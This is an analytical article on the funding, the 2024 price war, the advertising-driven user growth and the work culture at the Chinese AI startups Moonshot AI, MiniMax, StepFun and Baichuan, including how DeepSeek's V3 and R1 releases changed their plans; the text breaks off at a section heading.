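# Work culture at four Chinese AI startups under funding and price-war pressure: Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan

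## The four startups, their founders and their funding before May 2024

Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan are Chinese companies that develop large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They started in Beijing and Shanghai between the end of 2021 and the spring of 2023. By March 2024 investors had put at least $300 million into each of Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Baichuan; StepFun did not publish its figures. The press often groups the four with Zhipu (now also Z.ai) and 01.AI as China's "AI tigers", but the label is loose. Lin (2026), in *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing*, lists all six, while the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* has only four.

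The four startups were young, their product was expensive to make, and some of their competitors were among the largest companies in China. Price cuts and a cheaper rival soon added to the pressure, which changed what people at the startups worked on and how long a project could continue without results.

### What a model company pays for

All four startups set out to make their own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which a company can build many products. Engineers first pretrain a model by running it over a very large body of text until it predicts well what comes next. Pretraining uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the company pays for them before it knows how good the model will be. Running the trained model to answer requests, which is called inference, also takes computing power every time, so a free chatbot becomes more expensive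 to run as more people use it.

Companies measure and price all this in tokens, fragments of text that The Wire China equates with about four Latin characters or one Chinese character. A business that uses a model in its own software connects to it through an API, an interface between programs, and pays for each token it sends and receives. Moonshot charged $3.10 per million tokens for a version of K2, its main model of 2025.

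A developer can also publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone may then download this open-weight model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Journalists usually call this "open source", as does O'Brien (2026) in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, although the developer generally keeps the training data private. The licence can also set limits. Moonshot added a clause for K2, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), that requires a company to display the model's name prominently if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month.

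In February 2024 Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said the best existing models had taken 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure training effort. He was confident of reaching 10²⁶ within a year. Nvidia's H100, then the leading training chip, performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at a rent of $2 an hour. This crude estimate is probably too low, because US export rules barred the sale of the H100 to China and the figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and all inference costs.

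Customers' payments covered only a small part of this spending. Based on the growth rate Lin gives, MiniMax's revenue for all of 2024 was about $30 million. The spending also continues after a company trains a good model, because rivals release better ones and it has to train again. So a startup of this kind depends on repeated funding rounds. It sells shares, spends the money largely on computing, and has to show enough progress before the money runs out for investors to buy more shares, preferably at a higher price. Investors have a large say in what counts as progress. If they look at user numbers, the company has a reason to pursue them, even if its researchers would rather work on something else.

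### The founders and what they built first

MiniMax is the oldest of the four. Yan Junjie founded it in Shanghai at the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared. He had been a vice-president at SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for image recognition, and had helped run its research. MiniMax began making consumer products early. Its first app, Glow, let people invent characters and chat with them, as did the later apps Talkie (for users abroad) and Xingye (for China). Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, invested in 2023. In March 2024 the press reported that Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, was leading a round of at least $600 million at a valuation of about $2.5 billion.

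Wang Xiaochuan was the best-known businessman among the founders. He had built the search engine Sogou and run it until Tencent bought it in 2021. In April 2023 he started Baichuan in Beijing with about $50 million, partly his own money. Baichuan published the weights of a small model that June and of larger ones within months. In October 2023 it raised $300 million from a group that included Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi.

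StepFun was also founded in April 2023. Its founder, Jiang Daxin, had spent most of his career at Microsoft, where he became a vice-president and worked on the Bing search engine. He gave the Shanghai company very little publicity in its first year. In March 2024 it presented its first model, Step-1, and a preview of Step-2, which had a trillion parameters (weights). Step-2 was unusually large for such a young company, a sign that Jiang meant to compete on pretraining.

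Yang Zhilin, born in 1992 according to Tech Buzz China (2026), was the youngest of the four founders and the closest to university research. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and worked at Google and Meta. He was first author of two much-cited papers. Transformer-XL extended the length of text a language model could take into account, and XLNet improved how such models learn relations between words. His supervisor, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told The Wire China that Apple had tried to recruit Yang and that postdoctoral posts at Stanford or MIT were within reach. Salakhutdinov recalled Yang answering, "If I don't do a start up, I will always regret it."

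Yang went back to China in 2019 and contributed to two of the country's earliest large models, Pangu and Wudao. He founded Moonshot in Beijing in April 2023. Caixin's *【商圈】月之暗面杨植麟* (2026) notes that it was his second company. Its Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. The Wire China names three co-founders, all from Tsinghua: Zhang Yutao, Wu Yuxin, and Zhou Xinyu, who had played in a rock band with Yang. Other accounts add a fifth founder, Zhang Yutong, now the company's president.

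In October 2023 Moonshot released its first model and a chatbot, Kimi, which is also Yang's English name. Kimi could take in 200,000 Chinese characters at once, and five months later it could take in two million. The company raised $1 billion in February 2024. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, put Alibaba's investment in Moonshot at $800 million.

### Investors who were also competitors

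By the spring of 2024, Alibaba had backed three of the four startups and Tencent had backed two. Tencent bought into Moonshot later that year. Both companies were building their own models, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan, and both rented out the cloud computing that a young model company needs.

MiniMax's prospectus, published before its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, shows how closely these roles can overlap. Citing the prospectus, Lin reports that Alibaba would hold 12.52% of the company after the listing and Tencent 2.37%, and that MiniMax bought $54.9 million of services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025. Those purchases from Alibaba, which also sold a competing model, equaled about 70% of MiniMax's $79 million revenue for the full year.

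Lin sees a broad alignment of interests in these ties, which may help explain investors' confidence. The argument has some merit, since a large shareholder has a reason to keep the company alive and a cloud provider gains when its customer grows. But Alibaba did not need any particular startup to succeed, because it could earn money from computing whichever one won. It could also afford to sell access to Qwen very cheaply, as it began to do in May 2024. A startup could not match that for long without raising more money from its investors, which included Alibaba.

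DeepSeek, a model company in Hangzhou, had none of these arrangements. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran High-Flyer, a quantitative fund, which trades securities using mathematical models. According to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the fund had at one point exceeded 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). Most of that was clients' money, but High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek from its own earnings. In May 2023, it gave its model-making arm the DeepSeek name and the research aim of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

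Liang therefore had no outside shareholders waiting to see user numbers. Lily Yu, who interviewed him in July 2024, described DeepSeek as the most discreet of China's seven large-model startups. Such discretion is harder for a company that has to raise money every year. But the arrangement was vulnerable because it depended on the profits of one trading business and on Liang's willingness to keep spending them.

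### Yang's plan in February 2024

In a long interview that month with the Chinese technology publication Overseas Unicorn, Yang said he wanted Moonshot to combine "OpenAI's technology idealism" with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. That wording comes from ChinaTalk's translation, and a second English version is similar, with "techno-idealism" and a "philosophy of commercialization". Yang argued that a company with no interest in commercial value would struggle to make a great product or improve an already great technology.

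Much of Moonshot's early plan followed from Yang's belief that the lasting value of an AI product lies in personalised interaction. Developers usually adapted a model to a person or task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on special data. Yang expected fine-tuning to disappear, because a model that could hold someone's entire history in memory and follow instructions well would need no retraining to suit that person. Moonshot therefore decided to work first on long context, the ability to handle a large amount of text at one time. The first result was Kimi's 200,000-character capacity, the feature that made it well known.

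The ByteDance half of the formula concerned user data. Yang conceded that making the base model bigger still improved language models far more than collecting data from users did, but he expected this to reverse eventually. He argued that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. He saw the product and AGI as ends in themselves.

Moonshot therefore had two expensive needs, enough computing power to build a frontier model and a mass audience. In China, winning that audience meant competing with companies that already had one. Moonshot's founder believed that user data would one day matter more than the base model, which gave the company a good reason to spend money on acquiring users early, as it did in 2024.

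Readers may have reason to discount the interview somewhat. Yang gave it in the month of the $1 billion round, and when the interviewers asked which story a model company should tell, he replied that this depends on the mindset of investors. Still, the order of work he described matches what Moonshot had already released.

### The evidence on working life

The firmest evidence on these companies is financial. MiniMax has had to publish audited accounts since its listing, and they show what it earned, spent and lost, but little about how its staff worked. Founders' letters and interviews reveal more of the reasoning behind decisions, but they are also meant to persuade. DoNews' *Kimi* page summarizes an internal Moonshot letter from December 31, 2025, in which the company told staff that it held more than 10 billion yuan in cash and was in no hurry to list on a stock exchange. Less than three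 months later, the same page carried a report from an unnamed source that Moonshot was considering a listing in Hong Kong. Both can be true, but staff who relied on the letter alone would have had a poor idea of the timetable. Reports of layoffs usually rely on employees who have good reasons to speak anonymously. Their accounts are more credible when several agree, but outsiders can seldom check their numbers.

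Liu Mo, an independent writer, wrote the fullest account of daily life at any of the four startups after spending 100 hours inside Moonshot for the magazine Renwu. Renwu published it on March 31, 2026, and the China technology analyst Rui Ma translated it into English. Moonshot let Liu (2026) interview any willing employee and sit in on any meeting that did not touch on trade secrets. The company did not pay for the article or edit it. Liu spoke to thirty people, about a tenth of the staff, and nobody Liu asked refused.

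These are good conditions for a reporter, but they leave gaps. The company's only instruction was to "protect everyone", so Liu avoided questions that seemed too sensitive or likely to hurt people. The co-founders, who made the final decisions, gave no interviews, and Liu did not press them. The article identifies employees only by English first names, so readers cannot tell how senior most of them were. Nearly all still worked there while the company's valuation was climbing steeply, and the sharpest criticism comes from someone who had left. Liu is also an admirer who compares the staff to a swarm of geniuses. At least one date looks wrong. Liu writes that Kimi went viral over Lunar New Year 2024 for its two-million-character capacity, but Moonshot did not announce that capacity until March, after the holiday. The employees' accounts of their own work, including crying and thinking about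 resigning, are more useful than the article's larger claims about the company.

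## Price cuts and paid user growth in 2024

In early 2024, a Chinese model startup could earn money by selling tokens to businesses through an API or by building an app that consumers might eventually pay for. Token prices collapsed in May, which made apps look more promising, but attracting users also cost money, and ByteDance was competing for the same people.

### The price cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek moved first, releasing a model called DeepSeek-V2 on May 6 at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input and 2 yuan for the same amount of output. Model companies usually charge more for output because writing text takes a model more computing time than reading it. Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had all followed by May 22, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. Most of the other prices below,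 all in yuan per million tokens, come from KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* and Fortune (2024).

| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 (input), 2 (output) |
| May 11 | Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| May 15 | ByteDance Doubao Pro | new price list | 0.8 |
| May 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| May 21 | Alibaba Qwen-Max | about 120 | 40 |
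| May 21 | Baidu Ernie Speed, Ernie Lite | paid | free |
| May 22 | Tencent Hunyuan-Lite, iFlytek Spark Lite | paid | free |

ByteDance claimed that Doubao Pro cost business customers 99% less than the industry average, which would put the average at about 80 yuan per million input tokens. But DeepSeek had already been charging 1 yuan for nine days, and Doubao Pro was only 20% cheaper than that. ByteDance's figure makes sense only in comparison with the most expensive models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Disruption Banking reports that Qwen-Max cost 0.04 yuan per 1,000 input tokens after a 67% discount, which implies an old price of about 120 yuan per million.

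The free offers were also more limited than they sounded. Yicai Global describes the two models Baidu gave away as flagships, but Fortune calls them lighter versions, as does Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market*. Alibaba still charged eighty times as much for Qwen-Max as for Qwen-Long, and iFlytek charged 21 yuan for its best model. A startup with a clearly better model could therefore still charge more, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in 2026. Charging more was harder in 2024, when a startup's best model had to compete with Qwen-Max, which Alibaba had cut to a third of its old price.

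A business that ran a billion tokens a month through Qwen-Long paid 20,000 yuan before Alibaba's price cut and 500 yuan after it. Any company that matched the discount needed forty times as much usage to earn the same revenue, and it still had to pay for the computing behind every token.

Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought Alibaba was probably responding to ByteDance. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng gave a similar account in his July interview with Lily Yu. He said DeepSeek had simply set its prices slightly above cost. In his view, Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product, and ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's prices with a flagship model. Liang had not expected this, because he believed the large companies' models cost much more to run and would lose money at such prices. He had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as more efficient, but people inside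 the large companies also described losses.

### Why a large company can sell below cost

Gross margin is the share of a sale left after the direct cost of providing it, which for tokens is mostly computing. Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty* cites a report by the business magazine Caijing, which spoke to several executives at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu's cloud division and other companies. They said the gross margin on inference was more than 60% before May 2024, similar to that of foreign competitors, and below zero after the price cuts.

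A company with a 60% margin spends 4 yuan on computing to sell 10 yuan of tokens. It breaks even if it cuts the price by 60%, but after a 97% cut it receives 0.30 yuan for the same tokens, which still cost 4 yuan to produce unless it also finds a cheaper way to produce them. DeepSeek had found a cheaper way with DeepSeek-V2, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token and stores a compressed record of the conversation so far, which lets one chip serve more customers at once. So a price of 1 yuan was not necessarily a loss for every company, and the executives' figures probably describe their own companies, and only roughly.

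Alibaba and ByteDance could treat such losses as a marketing expense. A business that signs up for a cheap Qwen model may also rent servers, storage and databases from Alibaba, which makes money on them. ByteDance can cover losses with its advertising income. Both companies also run large numbers of chips for their other services, and serving a few more requests on an otherwise idle chip costs little beyond electricity. If competitors run out of money, the remaining companies can raise prices later.

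A startup that sells mainly tokens has no other product to make up the loss. It also tends to rent its computing from a cloud company, so it pays that company's profit margin on top of the cost of the chips. If Alibaba sets a price at which it just breaks even, a startup that rents from Alibaba loses money by matching it.

Fu, citing Sina Technology, reports that the first $800 million of Moonshot's $1 billion round included $790 million from a group led by Alibaba, and that the agreement required Moonshot to place $600 million in an escrow account for spending on Alibaba Cloud. If so, much of the investment would return to Alibaba as cloud revenue. The escrowed money gave Moonshot plenty of computing, but the company could not use it for salaries or advertising.

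SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that sells tokens, shows what happens without other profits to cover losses. It mostly runs models other developers have made, so unlike the four startups, it did not have to pretrain a frontier model. Even so, its gross margin fell from 39.4% in 2024 to minus 24% in 2025, when its services cost 1.24 yuan to provide for every yuan of revenue, according to 经济参考报's *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (2026). It also gave away 54 million yuan in token vouchers, compared with 55 million in revenue. At the end of the year it had enough money for about 18 months.

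### How the startups responded

Baichuan stayed out of the price war. Wang Xiaochuan told reporters of the decision on May 22, when the company introduced its first consumer app, Baixiaoying. He said the cuts would have little effect because selling to businesses was not Baichuan's main work, and that the company would concentrate on building a hugely popular app.

StepFun had presented its first model only that March and probably had few API customers to lose. Moonshot did announce a discount in August 2024, but only on context caching, which lets customers pay to store a long document so that the model does not have to process it again for every question. Shen reports in *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot cuts LLM feature price amid fierce domestic competition* that Moonshot halved the storage fee from 10 to 5 yuan per million tokens per minute. Storing a 100,000-token manual for an hour then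 cost 30 yuan instead of 60. The discount helped people who worked with long documents, Kimi's speciality, but it did not lower the basic token price and was far more limited than Alibaba's price cuts in May.

MiniMax's audited figures are the best evidence of how the price war affected a startup, and the damage was smaller than the May headlines suggest. In its prospectus, MiniMax reports that revenue from its API and other business services rose from $2.7 million in 2023 to $8.7 million in 2024, while the gross margin on this revenue fell from 75.1% to 63.2%. Besides text tokens, this revenue includes licences, custom work, and speech and video models, which may have been easier to sell at a profit. The gross margin also excludes all training costs.

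The number of MiniMax's business customers who spent at least $50 grew from about 100 to 700, while their average spending fell. MiniMax presents this as good news because it was reaching smaller customers. That may well be true, but lower token prices would also have lowered the average.

MiniMax's $8.7 million in revenue from business customers was very little compared with the $140.6 million it spent on computing for training that year. If it had charged those customers twice as much and kept them all, the revenue would have covered about an eighth of that bill. The startups had hardly any API income to lose in the price war, but they lost the prospect of earning much more, at least until they had models that customers would pay extra for.

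Founders disagreed about what to do instead. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, said his company was committed to consumer products and would not do loss-making work for businesses. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, thought businesses were more willing to pay than consumers. Fu is sceptical of both routes and compares selling to businesses in 2024 to drinking poison to quench a thirst, but thinks the startups had to do it.

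### Kimi's advertising

One founder told Fu that people in the industry spent 2023 discussing products and how to catch up with foreign technology, but that their biggest problem in 2024 was user growth.

Kimi's technical advantage at the start of 2024 did not last. Within a month of Moonshot raising Kimi's input limit to two million characters, Alibaba announced a limit of ten million for its own chatbot and the software company 360 announced five million. Baidu followed. People who had chosen Kimi because it could read a whole book now had several free alternatives, so Moonshot had to find other ways to attract users.

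Moonshot bought most of its advertising on Bilibili, a video site popular with students and young professionals, and outbid nearly everyone else there. One video maker who regularly took paid commissions told Fu that only one other client, the discount shopping company Pinduoduo, had comparable money. Smaller competitors could not match what Moonshot paid for each new user.

ByteDance owns Douyin, one of the largest places to advertise in China, and industry insiders told Fu that for a while Douyin accepted almost no advertising for other companies' chatbots. When ByteDance advertised Doubao on Douyin, it gave up the revenue it could have earned by selling the space to another advertiser, whereas Moonshot had to pay cash to an outside company. ByteDance then targeted Kimi on Bilibili as well, buying the search term "Kimi" so that people who looked for Moonshot's chatbot saw an advertisement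 for Doubao. Zhipu and others moved to advertising on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and the social network Weibo.

Doubao widened its lead in the second half of the year, growing from 27.5 million monthly users at the end of June to 56 million in November, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited in Peng's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*. Kimi came second with about 22 million.

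The companies did not publish what they spent. The marketing analytics firm AppGrowing estimated that AI companies spent more than 500 million yuan (about $70 million) promoting their apps in the third quarter of 2024, Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post. AppGrowing worked from public data, so the total is rough.

### What a Kimi user cost

Customer acquisition cost is what a company spends, mostly on advertising, to gain one new user. Fu repeats an estimate from unnamed investors that Moonshot paid 12 to 13 yuan for each new Kimi user. Fu's version has some obvious errors. It dates the estimate to early 2023, before Moonshot existed, and gives a daily cost of at least 200,000 yuan. The second number makes much more sense as 200,000 new users a day:

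12.5 yuan × 200,000 users = 2.5 million yuan a day, or about 0.9 billion yuan ($125 million) a year.

This is about 75 million yuan a month, which fits the monthly advertising budget of "tens of millions" that Liu reports. Spending 200,000 yuan a day would come to only 6 million a month.

The 0.9 billion yuan is an estimate built on second-hand figures, and it is probably too high for 2024 as a whole because it annualizes the rate of a busy period. At 2.5 million yuan a day, Moonshot alone would have accounted for almost half of AppGrowing's third-quarter total for the entire industry. On the other hand, Fu cites press reports that a registered user on Bilibili cost at least 30 yuan. If Moonshot had paid that price for every user, the annual figure would be about 2.2 billion yuan.

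A new user is only worth the money if they stay. At 200,000 a day, Moonshot would have gained 73 million users in a year. QuestMobile counted about 22 million monthly Kimi users in November 2024, while *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs; Launches New Math Reasoning Model* (Sun, 2024) gives more than 36 million for October. Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure includes, since people could also use Kimi on the web and inside WeChat. By the lower figure, Moonshot kept at most 30% of the users it paid for, and each one who stayed cost about 41 yuan. By the higher figure, it kept at most half, at about 25 yuan each. Both calculations overstate how well the advertising worked, because some users came without it and several million of those active in any month had only just signed up.

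Kimi's users did not visit very often, either. Fu cites web traffic data showing about 24 million visits from 4 million visitors in July 2024, or about six visits each. Moonshot had to pay for inference on every visit, and hardly any users paid. They could tip Kimi between 5.2 and 399 yuan for priority at busy times, but Fu thinks this was closer to market research than to a business model.

Fu compares this with Meituan and Didi, China's largest food-delivery and ride-hailing companies, which spent heavily on discounts until people were used to ordering from them and then withdrew the discounts. Moonshot was in a weaker position. A ride-hailing service improves for passengers as more drivers join, and more passengers attract more drivers. Chatbots in 2024 had little of this network effect, and a student who grew tired of Kimi could quickly install Doubao instead.

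Moonshot had reasons to keep advertising. Fast growth reassured investors, and a new funding round in August 2024 valued the company at $3.3 billion. Yang Zhilin also wanted user data for the long term, but that also depended on retention, because someone who tries a chatbot once and leaves provides very little data. If Sina's account of the escrow is accurate, though, Moonshot could spend only about $200 million of that first $800 million on anything other than Alibaba's cloud, and a year of advertising at the estimated rate would have used more than half of that $200 million.

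### What the other three spent on their apps

MiniMax spent $84.9 million on promotion in 2024, almost four times as much as in 2023. This was nearly three times its revenue and about twice what it paid its research and development staff. Most of its users were on the character-chat apps Talkie and Xingye.

MiniMax gained 104 million new app users that year, spending an average of $0.81 (about 6 yuan) on promotion for each. That average is lower than Kimi's, but the user total includes people who arrived without seeing an advertisement, and it counts devices and accounts, so one person can be counted several times. The apps averaged 19.1 million monthly users, and about 650,000 people paid for something during the year. MiniMax spent around $130 on promotion per paying user. The apps brought in $21.8 million, or about $33 per paying user, though two-thirds of that came from showing advertisements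 to users of Talkie and Xingye.

Even without the cost of promotion, the apps' direct costs exceeded their revenue by 8%. The API business made a profit on the same basis. In 2024 MiniMax lost far more on finding users for its apps than it could have lost through lower token prices.

It is hard to say how much of the advertising was necessary. MiniMax says it was exploring different ways to gain users when it first began selling products. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent 31% less on promotion than a year earlier and gained 48% more new users. Most of the increase came from Hailuo AI, its video generator, which attracted 37 million people. Talkie and Xingye gained slightly fewer new users than before, and monthly use of the company's general assistant fell by a third. A popular new product seems to have attracted more new users than the advertising had, although the cut may have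 hurt the older apps.

At its 2024 rate of loss, MiniMax could afford these experiments for more than three years. It ended the year with about $850 million in cash, deposits and financial investments, and lost $244 million, excluding paper changes in the value of its shares and some smaller items.

Less information is available on StepFun and Baichuan. According to TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze*, StepFun was the only one of the six AI tigers that did not cut or pause its advertising in early 2025. Its role-playing app, Maopaoya, was in the same market as Talkie and Xingye. By June 2026, according to DoNews, StepFun had stopped promoting Maopaoya and moved it into its main app, which was not among China's ten most-used AI apps. Baichuan's Baixiaoying did not become a mass product.

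Xingye shows that a startup could still build an audience in China if it avoided competing directly with Doubao. Its user count doubled during 2024, according to iDigital's *2024年移动端AI应用场景研究报告* (2025). Average use rose to 66.5 minutes a month, or a little over two minutes a day, still low for an entertainment app.

### The Christmas Eve meeting

Moonshot staff reported on user growth at weekly meetings and worked to holiday deadlines. Liu's account of the company opens with one of these meetings, on the night of December 24, 2024, about a month before Lunar New Year. Kimi had gained a great many users around the previous Lunar New Year, and the company had high hopes of doing so again.

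An employee whom Liu calls Julian was responsible for the holiday marketing plan. She was 26, had left university two years earlier and had no previous experience in the industry, yet she was one of Moonshot's earliest employees. She had already revised the plan six times without satisfying the co-founders, and now it needed another upgrade or might have to be scrapped. If she started again, she would also need product staff and engineers to build whatever the new plan required in time for the holiday, which was unlikely. She cried in front of more than 30 colleagues.

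About 20 employees, most of them as inexperienced as Julian, reported in turn on advertising, public relations, existing users and overseas marketing. Everyone discussed the reports and the co-founders made the final decisions. The meeting ended at around 4 a.m.

The arrangement gave very young people a lot of responsibility but no authority to make final decisions. Julian had to produce a plan to repeat the company's best month, but she could not approve it, and after six attempts she still had no version that the people in charge would accept. More advertising money would not have solved this. Moonshot was already spending tens of millions of yuan a month, and in Liu's view it still looked clumsy beside its fast-rising competitors.

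Liu describes only one night and does not say how often meetings ran so late. There is also no record of what the co-founders thought was wrong with the plan. Their objections hardly mattered, because DeepSeek took the public's attention in January 2025 and Moonshot halted its advertising in February.

### The first cuts

Moonshot had started dropping products before that meeting. In September 2024 it stopped updating two apps for users abroad, the character-chat app Ohai and the music-video maker Noisee. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s Yang Zhilin Claims to Have Taken the Initiative* also mentions reports that several heads of overseas products had resigned. More than ten people left, and at least two of them started their own companies and began talking to investors.

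Yang gave his explanation in November 2024, when he presented a new model for mathematical reasoning on the first anniversary of Kimi's public launch. He said Moonshot had chosen to do fewer things, and that one of its main lessons of the year was to pick a few important things and do them well. He also wanted to keep the staff smaller than at competing startups, because he thought expanding the team too much would have a "fatal impact on innovation". He thought the best way to keep it small was to cut businesses.

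Pandaily's headline presents this as a claim, and some doubt is reasonable because a founder whose overseas managers have just resigned would prefer to describe the result as a decision. But the two explanations could both be true. Moonshot was competing with a much richer company for Chinese users, and cutting two foreign apps with separate teams was an obvious way to save money and attention. People who had joined to build those apps then had little reason to stay.

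When reporters asked Yang about Doubao, he said that he did not want to pay too much attention to competition, because competition itself creates no value. He did not apply this rule to Kimi's marketing. Five weeks later, his growth staff worked in a conference room until 4 a.m. on a plan to win more users over the holiday.

The reporters also asked about AI specialists who were leaving startups for large companies. Yang called this normal, saying that many companies had tried to build models at first and fewer were doing so now. He did not discuss what the specialists gained by leaving, but ByteDance and Alibaba could probably offer them plenty of chips and a salary that did not depend on the next funding round. Both companies had also just shown that they could sell tokens at prices few startups could afford to match.

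Yang seems to have been serious about keeping Moonshot small. When Liu visited in early 2026, it was worth about $16 billion and had just over 300 employees.

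## How DeepSeek's models changed the startups' plans in early 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, two days after the late meeting about Moonshot's holiday campaign. Anyone could download it, and it was about as good as the best American chatbots of the time. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025) gives its training cost as $5.576 million, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek because its figure covers only computing for the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. Still, each of the four startups could have paid for a run several times as expensive.

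R1, a reasoning model, followed on January 20, 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer. OpenAI had introduced its first, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems. The model attempted each problem many times, a program checked the answers, and the training made the successful approaches more likely. R1 performed nearly as well as o1 at a much lower price. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

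The analyst Grace Shao says in The Korea Times' *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025) that until early 2025, many Chinese startups were turning to consumer apps and hoping to make money as companies had in the mobile internet era. That plan assumed that paying to attract users would give a startup a lasting advantage. Many people had doubted that a little-known Chinese company could win respect around the world through its model alone. DeepSeek did so within weeks and, without advertising, gained a larger audience than any of the startups.

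### DeepSeek's users and Kimi's

DeepSeek launched its free app on January 11. The research firm iResearch estimated how many devices in China people used for each AI app every month. These are some of the figures that 李 (2025) published for the firm, in millions of devices:

| App | January 2025 | February 2025 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.9 | 88.3 | 105.5 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 48.2 | 59.1 | 74.1 |
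| Kimi (Moonshot) | 17.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0.9 | 14.1 | 42.9 |

Kimi had been available for more than a year, and Moonshot had advertised it heavily for much of that time. DeepSeek passed Kimi in its first month and was on five times as many devices by March.

KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* cites a different count. The tracking site Aicpb.com put DeepSeek's average at 22.2 million daily users that month, about 42% of ChatGPT's. That average seems too high, since the app was out for only three weeks of January and became famous near the end. The figure may cover only the last days of the month.

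Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek's Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* puts DeepSeek at 35 million daily users within a few weeks and Kimi in the low tens of millions. The Kimi figure is probably monthly. Kimi was used on about 20 million devices a month, so the average user would have had to open it every other day for it to reach 10 million users a day. Web traffic from the previous summer suggested that the average user visited about six times a month.

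Kimi was on 3.7 million more devices in March than in January, and Doubao was on 26 million more. These figures don't fully support 李's conclusion that a startup that makes a technical breakthrough replaces its competitors and takes all their commercial gains. Many of DeepSeek's users probably either had never tried a chatbot before or kept using their old one as well.

Large companies could also still build an audience quickly. Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao in February and promoted the app heavily, and it grew from under a million devices to almost 43 million in two months. Once the excitement around DeepSeek passed, its daily downloads fell from a peak of more than 3 million in February to 500,000 in March, according to figures from the analytics firm DataEye in CIW's *AI apps battle for China’s mobile mindshare*. CIW puts this down partly to limited computing power and the lack of a major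 advertising campaign.

Paying to attract users still worked, but it had become a poor choice for Moonshot. A company with a better model could get users without paying for them, and Tencent could run that same model in its own app and spend far more than Moonshot to promote it.

### Why Moonshot stopped advertising

TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Slashes Marketing Budget Amid DeepSeek Competition* (February 18, 2025) reported that Moonshot had suspended advertising on several Android channels and stopped working with outside advertising platforms. Moonshot did not comment, so both reported explanations for the cuts are second-hand.

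According to Pandaily's summary of a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, Moonshot internally attributed the advertising cut to "external factors and internal strategic changes". A day after the first reports, unnamed sources gave TMTPost a more flattering explanation. They said enthusiasm for DeepSeek had made people curious about AI products in general, and that Kimi was now growing well enough by itself to need less advertising. TMTPost described the halt as temporary.

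iResearch's figures support only part of the natural-growth explanation. Kimi's device count rose by 22% in February, but Moonshot may have been advertising for the first half of that month. In March, the first full month after the cut, it rose by about 0.1%. DataEye's figures point the same way, as Kimi dropped out of the March app rankings and CIW blames the reduced advertising. Kimi therefore held on to its audience without much advertising, at least for a month, but it stopped growing.

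The internal explanation is very vague. Pandaily's report is more specific, though it again relies on an unnamed source. According to the source, Moonshot's team reviewed DeepSeek's success, decided to focus on building models as good as the best available, and considered retraining its base models. It also chose to build a product modelled on OpenAI's new Deep Research, which searches the web over many steps and writes a report. This sounds like a real change of strategy, and it fits what Moonshot released later in the year.

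Moonshot was probably not about to run out of money. Pandaily estimates that it had close to 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash, though this is surely too high. Pandaily seems to have subtracted only the nearly $200 million in computing vouchers from the 11 billion yuan Moonshot had raised, ignoring everything the company had already spent. The estimate also conflicts with Sina's report that $600 million of Alibaba's money could be spent only on cloud computing.

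The savings were still large. TMTPost puts Kimi's advertising spending for October 2024 at 199 million yuan, much more than the monthly budget of "tens of millions" that Liu reports. At the October rate, a year of advertising would have cost about 2.4 billion yuan for an app that had no paid plans. That would have been a significant expense even for a company with several billion yuan in the bank, particularly if it also wanted to train a larger model.

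Moonshot probably cut its advertising because it had decided to put its money and attention into models, and the general interest in chatbots probably made this less painful than it would have been a few months earlier. Other startups came to similar decisions. StepFun, the one AI tiger that kept advertising, had raised several hundred million dollars in December 2024, so it was under less immediate pressure. It also had no chatbot as well known as Kimi, and may have had less advertising to cut.

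### How Moonshot's staff reacted

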